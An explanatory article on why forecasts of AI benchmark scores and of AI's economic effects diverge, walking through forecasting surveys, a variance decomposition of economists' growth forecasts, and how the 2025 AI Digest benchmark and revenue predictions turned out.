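# Why forecasts of AI benchmark scores and of AI's economic impact diverge

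## Benchmark milestones, economic milestones and the steps between them

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of 500 programming problems, for example, with the share solved as the score. Forecasters predict when the best systems will reach a given score, and also how AI will affect company revenue, jobs and economic growth. Forecasters who agree about the scores can disagree by decades about when the economic effects will arrive. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize. Lifland expected human-level AI around 2031, while Erdil argued that it was several decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement was how far each trusted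 benchmarks as a sign of progress towards human-level AI.

A benchmark milestone is a stated score that the best AI systems reach. A recent example comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the collection's Tier 4 that no AI system had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Every problem in the tier had then been solved by some AI at least once, which is a weaker result than one system solving them all in a single run. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. A harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026), soon followed. It consists of 68 problems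 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

An economic-impact milestone is a stated level of revenue, employment, growth or research automation against which one can check a forecast. One example would be a fall in the US labour-force participation rate to 60% by 2030. This rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and it was 62% when Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several hundred people to forecast it. Forecasts of growth concern either GDP or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Forecasts of company income usually concern annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $2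 billion in December has annualised revenue of $24 billion, regardless of its revenue in earlier months. Research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. One can measure it by the tasks the systems complete or by how much faster progress becomes.

### Why benchmark forecasts tend to cluster

A benchmark forecaster predicts one number. Even a forecaster who distrusts any single test can use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Economic quantities are easier for people to interpret differently. When Epoch AI reviewed a 2025 forecasting survey, it considered whether some respondents had mistaken annualised revenue for the year's total revenue.

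Many measures of AI capability have grown at a fairly steady rate, so they lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. A forecaster can extend that line. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI capabilities earned them largely by "taking log-linear graphs seriously". Forecasters have no such graph for whether job losses will set off a populist backlash, or whether tension over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips. Growth and employment fall in between. Statisticians have recorded both for decades, but AI has been around for very little of that time, so a forecaster who extends the old trend is assuming that AI will not change it.

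Benchmark forecasts can be checked much sooner than economic ones. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled forecasters about AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The rate is usually 50%, but the institute used a stricter 80%. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while it was still open, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. A forecaster who had expected slow progress could learn of the mistake in under three weeks. Karger and colleagues asked about growth and jobs in 2050, so those forecasts cannot be checked for more than two decades.

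Forecasters who agree can still all be wrong, for example if they extend the same trend line too cautiously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found much the same in 18 months of predictions. But frequent correction brings benchmark forecasters' predictions closer together even when their theories of AI differ.

### From a score to a change in the economy

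*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, separates three targets that forecasters often treat as one: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. A finer division has four steps between a benchmark score and a change in output or employment.

To have an economic effect, an AI system must do the task reliably in a real setting, and benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, such as adapting a language model, on which METR compares AI systems with human experts. The tasks give quick feedback, seldom run in parallel, and don't involve the millions of lines of code that AI research at a company does. The deployment gap is the difference between a system's benchmark score and its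 performance in ordinary use.

An AI system must also do the task at lower cost than a person, including the wages of whoever checks the results. Surveys set different cost thresholds. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lets the system cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. So when Karger and colleagues' respondents imagine highly capable AI and still forecast modest growth, they must doubt later steps between capability and growth rather than the systems' reliability or cost.

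Firms must then adopt the system. The adoption lag is the time between a technology being able to do something and its wide use for that purpose. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating new systems could lengthen it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, describe rapid growth in use, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption at work "widespread but shallow": workers use the tools across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers do. AI companies earn revenue when firms adopt their systems, whether or not those firms' output ever rises, so revenue can far exceed any effect on economic growth.

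Finally, firms must reorganise work around the system, because AI rarely speeds up a whole process. Suppose an insurer spends ten hours on a claim, six on paperwork and four on inspecting the damage. An AI system that does the paperwork in half an hour is twelve times as fast as the clerk, but the claim still takes four and a half hours, so the whole process is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant paperwork would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because inspection, the bottleneck, would still take four hours. To gain more, the insurer has to change how it inspects damage or decide which claims need no inspection.

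Output and employment change only after that, and employment could rise or fall. An insurer that handles claims twice as fast might halve its staff, or cut its prices and take on twice the business. Karger and colleagues note that standard economic models don't determine whether rapid technological change raises or lowers employment in the short run, in part because automating some tasks makes others more valuable. Carollo and colleagues, in work mostly finished in June 2026, judged AI's effects on US jobs and productivity to be small so far.

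Small differences of opinion about these steps add up to a large one about the result. Imagine two forecasters who both expect AI to reach some benchmark score by the end of 2027, and who want the probability that national output shows the effect by 2032. The optimist gives each of the four steps a probability of 0.8. The sceptic gives each 0.5. Multiplied out:

- optimist: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41
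- sceptic: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

Both 0.8 and 0.5 are reasonable estimates for any one step, but the optimist ends up considering the effect nearly seven times as likely as the other forecaster does. Any doubt they share about the benchmark date scales both results equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

The multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who multiplies four stand-alone probabilities will probably get too low a result, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, cheap and reliable systems make adoption more likely. If all four steps happened together or not at all, and each had a probability of 0.5, the probability of the result would also be 0.5. Some very low forecasts of economic impact may rest on this error, so it is worth asking any forecaster who uses a long chain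 of steps how the probabilities depend on one another.

If each of the four steps takes six months, a benchmark score reached in late 2027 leads to an economic effect in late 2029. If each takes three years, the effect comes in late 2039. Both dates would be earlier if the steps overlapped.

Evidence about a single step does not settle much. If the sceptic accepted 0.8 for reliability and kept 0.5 for the other steps, the result would rise only from 0.06 to 0.10. Forecasters who want to narrow the dispute therefore need bridging indicators, which are measurements between benchmark scores and economic outcomes for which the two sides predict different values. The best indicators would bear on several steps at once.

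### Whose forecasts they are

Forecasts in this debate often come from economists, particularly those who study AI, growth or technological change, and from AI company staff. The economists know the record of earlier technologies well. AI company staff often see new systems before the public does, and they also have a stake in the industry's success. Karger and colleagues sampled research and engineering employees at the firms that build or apply the most advanced models. The chief executives of AI companies make the best-known predictions, but they usually do so in interviews and essays and seldom fill in surveys.

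Superforecasters qualify by their forecasting record, whatever their field. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. The others earned the title through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitical questions held up over several years, but it may not carry over to AI. AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

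The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) brings these groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The first three rounds included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Roughly every month, the institute asks them five or six questions, decides in advance how it will judge the answers, and pays prizes for accuracy. Panellists also explain their answers in writing.

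LEAP's questions cover the inputs to AI, such as investment and electricity, as well as its capabilities, adoption and effects on society. One asks for the highest accuracy that any model will achieve on FrontierMath by certain dates, and another asks for the share of US work hours in which generative AI will assist. Because the same people answer both, LEAP can show whether forecasters who agree about scores disagree about how much AI will be used. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a round of questions about AI's effect on AI development.

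Survey results can also depend on who accepts the invitation. About 28% of LEAP's early respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and is very concerned about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main conclusions did not change. However, reweighting cannot correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents that nobody recorded.

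The AI Digest surveys are more informal. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 participants in its 2025 survey through its newsletter and posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers and inclined to expect very powerful AI soon. About half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned real-world matters such as AI companies' revenue. AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the group forecast is the median of each participant's median forecast, so a few extreme answers hardly change it.

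### Conditional forecasts, disagreement and uncertainty

An unconditional forecast is a person's view of an outcome with everything taken into account. A conditional forecast assumes that something else, such as rapid AI progress, has happened. Karger and colleagues collected both, asking for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and for growth and employment under each scenario, to separate disputes about AI from disputes about economics.

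Unconditional forecasts alone can hide both disputes. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a probability of 0.1 and expects annual growth of 6% if it happens and 2% if it does not. That person's average forecast is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4%. Another gives rapid progress a probability of 0.4 but expects it to raise growth only to 3%, with 2% otherwise: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4%. They report the same number and disagree about nearly everything behind it. (The sum is exact for averages. Surveys generally ask for medians, where it holds only roughly.)

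A conditional forecast does not estimate cause and effect. In Alexander's example, a stock-market crash might be more likely if the opposition wins an election, simply because a bad economy helps oppositions win. Similarly, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, spending on data centres will probably also be enormous, and that spending itself adds to growth. A forecast of high growth under that condition therefore combines the effects of the AI with those of the spending. AI forecasting systems may be less help with conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that they did markedly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the specialists Alexander consulted still rated the systems below the top superforecasters.

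A wide spread of forecasts can also mean two different things. People may disagree with each other, or each may be unsure. Murphy and colleagues tell these apart by asking panellists for a range as well as a best guess, usually the values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They fit a distribution to each person's answers, pool the distributions, and split the variance of the pool:

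total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the individual means

Suppose two people forecast the share of work hours in which AI will assist. If one expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average individual variance is 4 and the variance between their means is 100, so disagreement accounts for 96% of the variance in their pooled forecast. If both expect 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pooled variance is about the same, but all of it is uncertainty that they share. The pair who disagree should be able to name evidence that would prove one of them wrong, whereas the pair who share the same uncertainty can only wait. Even with that evidence, the first pair might still disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach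 very different conclusions.

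## A survey that separated views on AI capability from views on its economic effects

In March 2026, Karger and colleagues concluded from their survey of forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress that economists disagree much more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it will arrive. Five months earlier, Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had concluded the opposite from a collection of published forecasts.

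### The sample and the three scenarios

Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited (3%) finished it, though it took eight hours on average. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 "AI experts" (27 employees of AI companies and 25 think-tank researchers who work on AI policy). They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

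Most of the economists study growth and technology (43) or AI (24). Only two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Participants were less experienced and more often European than invitees. Only 26% had at least 21 years' experience, compared with 57% of invitees. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers by experience and region to compensate. This changed some results, lowering the economists' median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5% and the matching forecast of labour-force participation from 58% to 55%.

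Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, each covering research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days, draft novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots do household chores anywhere in the world faster and more reliably than most people.

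Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would pick each description as the closest match. The average answers were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The group averages are close, but people within each group differ a lot. The middle half of the economists' probability estimates ranged from 17% to 60% for the slow scenario and from 7% to 20% for the rapid one.

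### Forecasts of growth and participation

US output grew by an average of 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025. These are the median forecasts of annual growth, first with everything taken into account and then on the assumption of rapid AI progress:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
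| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The 2030 figures are averages for 2025–2029, and the 2050 figures for 2045–2049. The first period ends before the date the scenarios describe, so rapid progress could raise growth in those years only through systems that arrived during the period. The 2050 forecasts are a better guide to what respondents think very capable AI would do.

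The economists expected slightly more growth than most institutions do. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast with nine official and private forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%. The economists also expected TFP growth to rise a little, from about 1.0% a year recently to 1.2% in 2030 and 1.5% in 2050. Under rapid progress, they expected 2.0% in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050.

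Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the economists' rapid path and $43.7 trillion on their overall one, a 25% difference that results from one percentage point of annual growth over 25 years. But the United States has grown at 3.5% a year before, and no group's median forecast came near the 30% a year that some researchers think AI could bring.

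Economists forecast that labour-force participation would fall to 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or to 59.1% and 55.0% under rapid AI progress. Part of the decline is due to an ageing population. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared how far the rate would fall by 2050 from its February 2026 level of 62%. It would fall 7 points under rapid progress and 2.8 points under slow progress, and they attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is roughly 11 million of about 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. The comparison is rough and does not isolate AI's effect, because worlds with fast and slow AI progress would differ in other ways too.

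The economists were also much less sure about the rapid scenario. Their median 80% range ran from 1.0% to 7.0% for growth in 2050 and from 45.5% to 61% for participation.

### The economists' reasons

On average, the economists put a 61% probability on moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they forecast economic growth close to its recent trend. Karger and colleagues sorted the economists' written explanations with the help of language models and found that the most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Economists pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Karger and colleagues also report that some economists expected firms to move money from workers to computing first, with no gain in output until productivity caught up.

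Others expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration to cancel some of the gains. Some thought the supply of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres, would cap growth however capable AI became. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

The total factor productivity (TFP) forecasts had a more technical explanation. Data centres count as capital, so if workers produce more because firms have spent heavily on computing, much of the gain shows up in output per worker and little in TFP. One economist also argued that firms would spend years retraining staff and redesigning their processes before output rose. On that view, measured TFP would be low at first and jump later.

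The economists saw dangers as well as gains in rapid progress, including social unrest, large numbers of people leaving work, and catastrophes caused by AI itself, all of which would reduce output. Their forecasts reflect these dangers. The rapid scenario raises the top of the median economist's range for 2050 growth by two percentage points, but the bottom by only about half a point.

On labor force participation, economists weighed the jobs AI would replace against the new occupations that might appear, and many expected the new occupations to make up for the lost jobs in the long run. A few thought people might become rich enough to choose not to work.

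Respondents whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or even that the United States would still exist.

Most of the economists' reasons concern the adoption lag and bottlenecks, and would apply at almost any level of AI capability. This supports the view that their disagreements are about economics, but only modestly, because people often find reasons for a forecast after making it.

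### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues tested the point numerically, using a finer version of LEAP's split between disagreement and uncertainty. Each economist had given a median and a range (10th to 90th percentile) for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each of these forecasts to get its mean and variance.

They had no such ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and worked out what each person must believe about them. If p is a person's probability of rapid progress, then:

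overall mean = p × mean under rapid progress + (1 − p) × mean otherwise

An economist who gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance, and forecasts growth of 2.5% overall and 3.4% under rapid progress, must expect 2.4% growth without it. The variance of growth without rapid progress can be calculated in a similar way. Karger and colleagues excluded respondents' answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone cannot consistently give rapid progress a 40% chance, expect 8% growth if it happens, and be 90% sure that growth will stay below 5%.

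They then pooled the remaining distributions. One can picture this as a lottery that first draws a scenario, according to the group's average probabilities, then draws an economist, with more chance for those who thought that scenario likely, and finally draws a growth rate from that economist's distribution. The variance of the result has four sources. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares were:

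| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will arrive | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will arrive | 0.3% |

Uncertainty that economists share makes up more than four-fifths of the total. Nearly all the rest is disagreement about growth given the same level of AI. The pattern holds for 2050, when this disagreement accounts for 19.4% of the total among economists and 31.1% among AI experts, while disagreement about AI capability accounts for 0.3% and 0.4%.

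The last share is so small because of how it comes about. In the authors' derivation it equals:

(difference in expected growth between the two scenarios)² × variance of the economists' probabilities

The published figures imply that the pooled economists expected growth to be about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, and that their probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Differences in those probabilities therefore account for about 1.0² × 0.08² = 0.0064 of the total variance of 2.23, or 0.3%. The share is small because someone who expects rapid AI to add only one point to growth raises their forecast by a tenth of a point when they raise its probability from 10% to 20%.

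Two hypothetical economists, A and B, show the same thing. A gives rapid progress 10% and expects growth of 3.0% if it comes and 2.0% if not. B gives it 20% and expects 5.0% and 2.4%. Their overall means are:

- A: 0.10 × 3.0 + 0.90 × 2.0 = 2.10%
- B: 0.20 × 5.0 + 0.80 × 2.4 = 2.92%

The two forecasts are 0.82 percentage points apart, and B thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as A does. If A adopted B's probability and changed nothing else, A's forecast would rise to 0.20 × 3.0 + 0.80 × 2.0 = 2.20%, closing 0.10 points of the gap. If B adopted A's probability instead, B's forecast would fall to 0.10 × 5.0 + 0.90 × 2.4 = 2.66%, closing 0.26 points. Agreeing on the probability of rapid progress would therefore close between about an eighth and about a third of the gap. The rest comes from their different views of AI's economic effects.

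The variance method gives the probabilities an even smaller role, attributing only about 6% of the disagreement between A and B to them. Variance squares distances, so a source of disagreement a quarter as large as another counts for a sixteenth as much. Squaring also enlarges the survey's ratio of 16.1 to 0.3, which is more than fifty to one. In points of growth, the economists' views of AI's effects typically put them about 0.6 from the average, and their probabilities about 0.08. That ratio of about seven to one is still large, but it is a fairer summary.

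The method could have attributed more of the variance to disagreement about the scenarios than to disagreement about their effects. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters, who put the probability of rapid AI progress at 40% and 10% and expect economic growth of 8% and 6% if it happens. In this example, disagreement about the scenarios accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%, because both forecasters expect rapid progress to change the economy a great deal.

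### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's economic impact, shortly after arguing in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that people needed to make more of them. The fuller version of the collection, from November 2025, lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, with each one's estimate of the yearly growth due to AI. Twelve of the estimates are below three percentage points. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. The other two are 18 percentage points, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30, from a model that researchers at Epoch AI built.

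Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In this view, forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI capabilities will improve, and much less about AI's current impact, how fast firms will adopt it, or how easily its output can replace human work. The assumptions behind the forecasts fit this view. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, whereas Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a scenario in which AI can do every task within twenty. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* starts from the same contrast and identifies three questions behind it, the first of which is what kinds of work AI can do.

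These figures are forecasts in different senses. Acemoglu's estimate is meant as a forecast, whereas Korinek and Suh's 18% describes what would happen if full automation arrived. Ege Erdil, the Epoch AI model's lead author, has said that its 30% is not a personal prediction for US growth over the next ten years. Differences in assumed AI capability, from modest AI to AI that can do everything, are bound to explain much of the gap between the results. Learning whether Acemoglu and Korinek agree about economics would require asking Acemoglu what growth would follow from full automation, and Korinek what growth would follow from AI that affects 4.6% of tasks. The collection also mixes figures for the United States with figures for Europe, and TFP with GDP, and its two largest entries are total growth rates in a column for extra growth.

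### Weak points in the survey

Karger and colleagues did ask everyone about the same scenarios, but their result has weaknesses too, several of which bias it in the direction they found.

The economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was. Because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, it counts this as disagreement about effects instead of AI capability. The error is probably small. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so even a large difference in the probability of slow progress changes the overall forecast by only a fraction of 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the spread of their answers suggests that the error accounts for one or two per cent of the variance. Correcting it would raise the share due to disagreement about capability from 0.3% to several times that, still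 far below 16.1%.

Each scenario also combines several abilities, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may have different AI in mind, for example if one of them expects excellent software engineers but clumsy robots. In the survey, the resulting gap in their growth forecasts would look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. It covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI that far exceeds it, and people who expect the latter will reasonably forecast more growth.

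The contradictory answers dropped from the analysis are a more worrying problem, because they were not a random selection. An answer counts as contradictory when a person gives rapid progress a high probability and a large effect but keeps a narrow range for growth overall. The probability of rapid progress matters most for these people, so dropping them makes disagreement about capability look less important. For growth in 2030, the appendix shows that 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts were dropped. (The main text gives higher figures for economists, between 11% and 21% across all questions.) Dropping a few per cent of economists could hardly reverse the result, but the AI experts' figures deserve less trust.

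The survey form may have made answers more alike. It showed past values prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to them. It also listed the average probabilities that an earlier expert panel had given to the same three scenarios: about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Respondents who were unsure about AI progress could rely on these averages, which would reduce the measured disagreement about capability. In the growth forecasts, staying close to past values would shrink the expected effect of rapid progress and, through the squared term, shrink the role of the probabilities even more.

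Some of the 16.1% has little to do with AI, because economists also disagree about trade, immigration and ageing, and those disagreements affect their forecasts in every scenario. In the slow scenario, where AI matters least, the middle half of the forecasts for growth in 2030 ranged from 1.5% to 2.2%. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the merged slow and moderate scenarios. Forecasts diverged more when economists assumed rapid progress, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%, so views of AI's effects clearly matter. But the paper's treatment of the whole 16.1% as disagreement about the impact of AI goes too far.

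Few respondents held extreme views. The analysis capped the pooled growth distributions at 10% so that outliers would not dominate the variance. A quarter of the AI experts put growth in 2050 at 10% or more under rapid progress, so the cap did affect real opinions. Even so, this group's median was 5.3%, which does not fairly represent the view of anyone who expects 30% growth.

One comparison suggests that the main result would hold after correcting for these problems. In February 2026 Karger and colleagues gave a shorter version of the survey to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the main survey. The median forecast of overall growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both. For 2050 it was 3.0% in LEAP and 2.5% in the main survey. That gap is larger than the extra probability could produce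 if rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth. The two groups were made up of different economists, so the comparison is only suggestive. But in the main survey, too, the forecasts of economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely largely overlapped with those of the rest.

### Whether both can be right

Both conclusions can be right about the forecasters they describe. Disagreement about capability has a larger effect on growth forecasts when people expect capable AI to have a larger effect on the economy. Suppose one person gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%. If both think it would add one percentage point to economic growth, their growth forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If both think it would add 15 points, their forecasts differ by three points.

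Given how much the surveyed economists varied in the probabilities they gave for rapid AI and in their views about its effects, rapid AI would have to add about seven percentage points to growth before disagreement about its arrival mattered as much as disagreement about its effects. In practice, views about effects would probably spread out as the expected effect grew, which would raise the threshold. The economists expected rapid AI to add about one point. The two highest figures in Cunningham's collection are far above seven, so for people who take such growth seriously, the main question is whether and when that AI will arrive.

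But Cunningham's conclusion does not explain in general why forecasts differ. The economists in the survey assumed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, and their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5%. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18% once AI can do every task. These assumptions differ, since a few tasks that only people can do might hold back the whole economy, and the survey included a reminder that adoption could lag. But whether a few remaining tasks would do that, and how long adoption would take, are economic questions. Some of the difference between 3.5% and 18% must come from how people answer them, and Cunningham's collection cannot measure how much.

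## Forecasts that came due: benchmark scores and AI company revenue

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked 421 participants to forecast scores on five benchmarks and the revenue of three AI companies as of 31 December 2025. Their benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate. Although half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, they underestimated revenue by almost half.

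### Benchmark scores in the 2025 survey

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
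| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code that an AI system starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, but scores can exceed 1. Scores on the other benchmarks are the share of tasks solved.

The median FrontierMath forecast was within a percentage point of the outcome, but this overstates how well participants predicted it, because the median fell between two larger errors in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. About a third of participants had already answered, and their median was roughly 30% too low. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

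The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where participants underestimated scores. Some assumed that the tasks were too hard for quick progress and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, participants overestimated scores. They reasoned, sensibly, that companies were training hard for the test and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the ceiling once they start to rise.

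Some of the outcomes are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in the middle of the year. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have scored higher.

Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the others averaged +0.059, on a survey scoring scale where individual results ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave neither group much reason to change its date for human-level AI.

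Forecasts on the remaining questions were mixed in accuracy. OpenAI rates its own models by how dangerous they could be in several areas. Participants thought it likely that the ratings for hacking and for acting autonomously would rise from low to medium, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but only about 0.6% did.

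### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome on the benchmark questions, but only 58% did on revenue.

The forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure was out of date. The survey form gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, for a total of about $6.4 billion. Many participants also wrote that they were extending growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

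The two errors were about equally large. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stale figure, and the outcome was 4.75 times the correct one, so:

outcome ÷ forecast = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

With the correct starting figure and the same growth, the forecast would have been about $21.8 billion. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because it applies threefold growth to the corrected figure and gets $19.2 billion.

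Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In a review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports forecasting $17 billion by tripling the figure on the form. Besides underestimating revenue, Cotra was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and notes that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical use. Cotra first suspected a different error, that of misreading the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. The three companies' total revenue for 2025 did come to about $17 billion, but this was only a little over half the annualised December figure because revenue was growing so fast.

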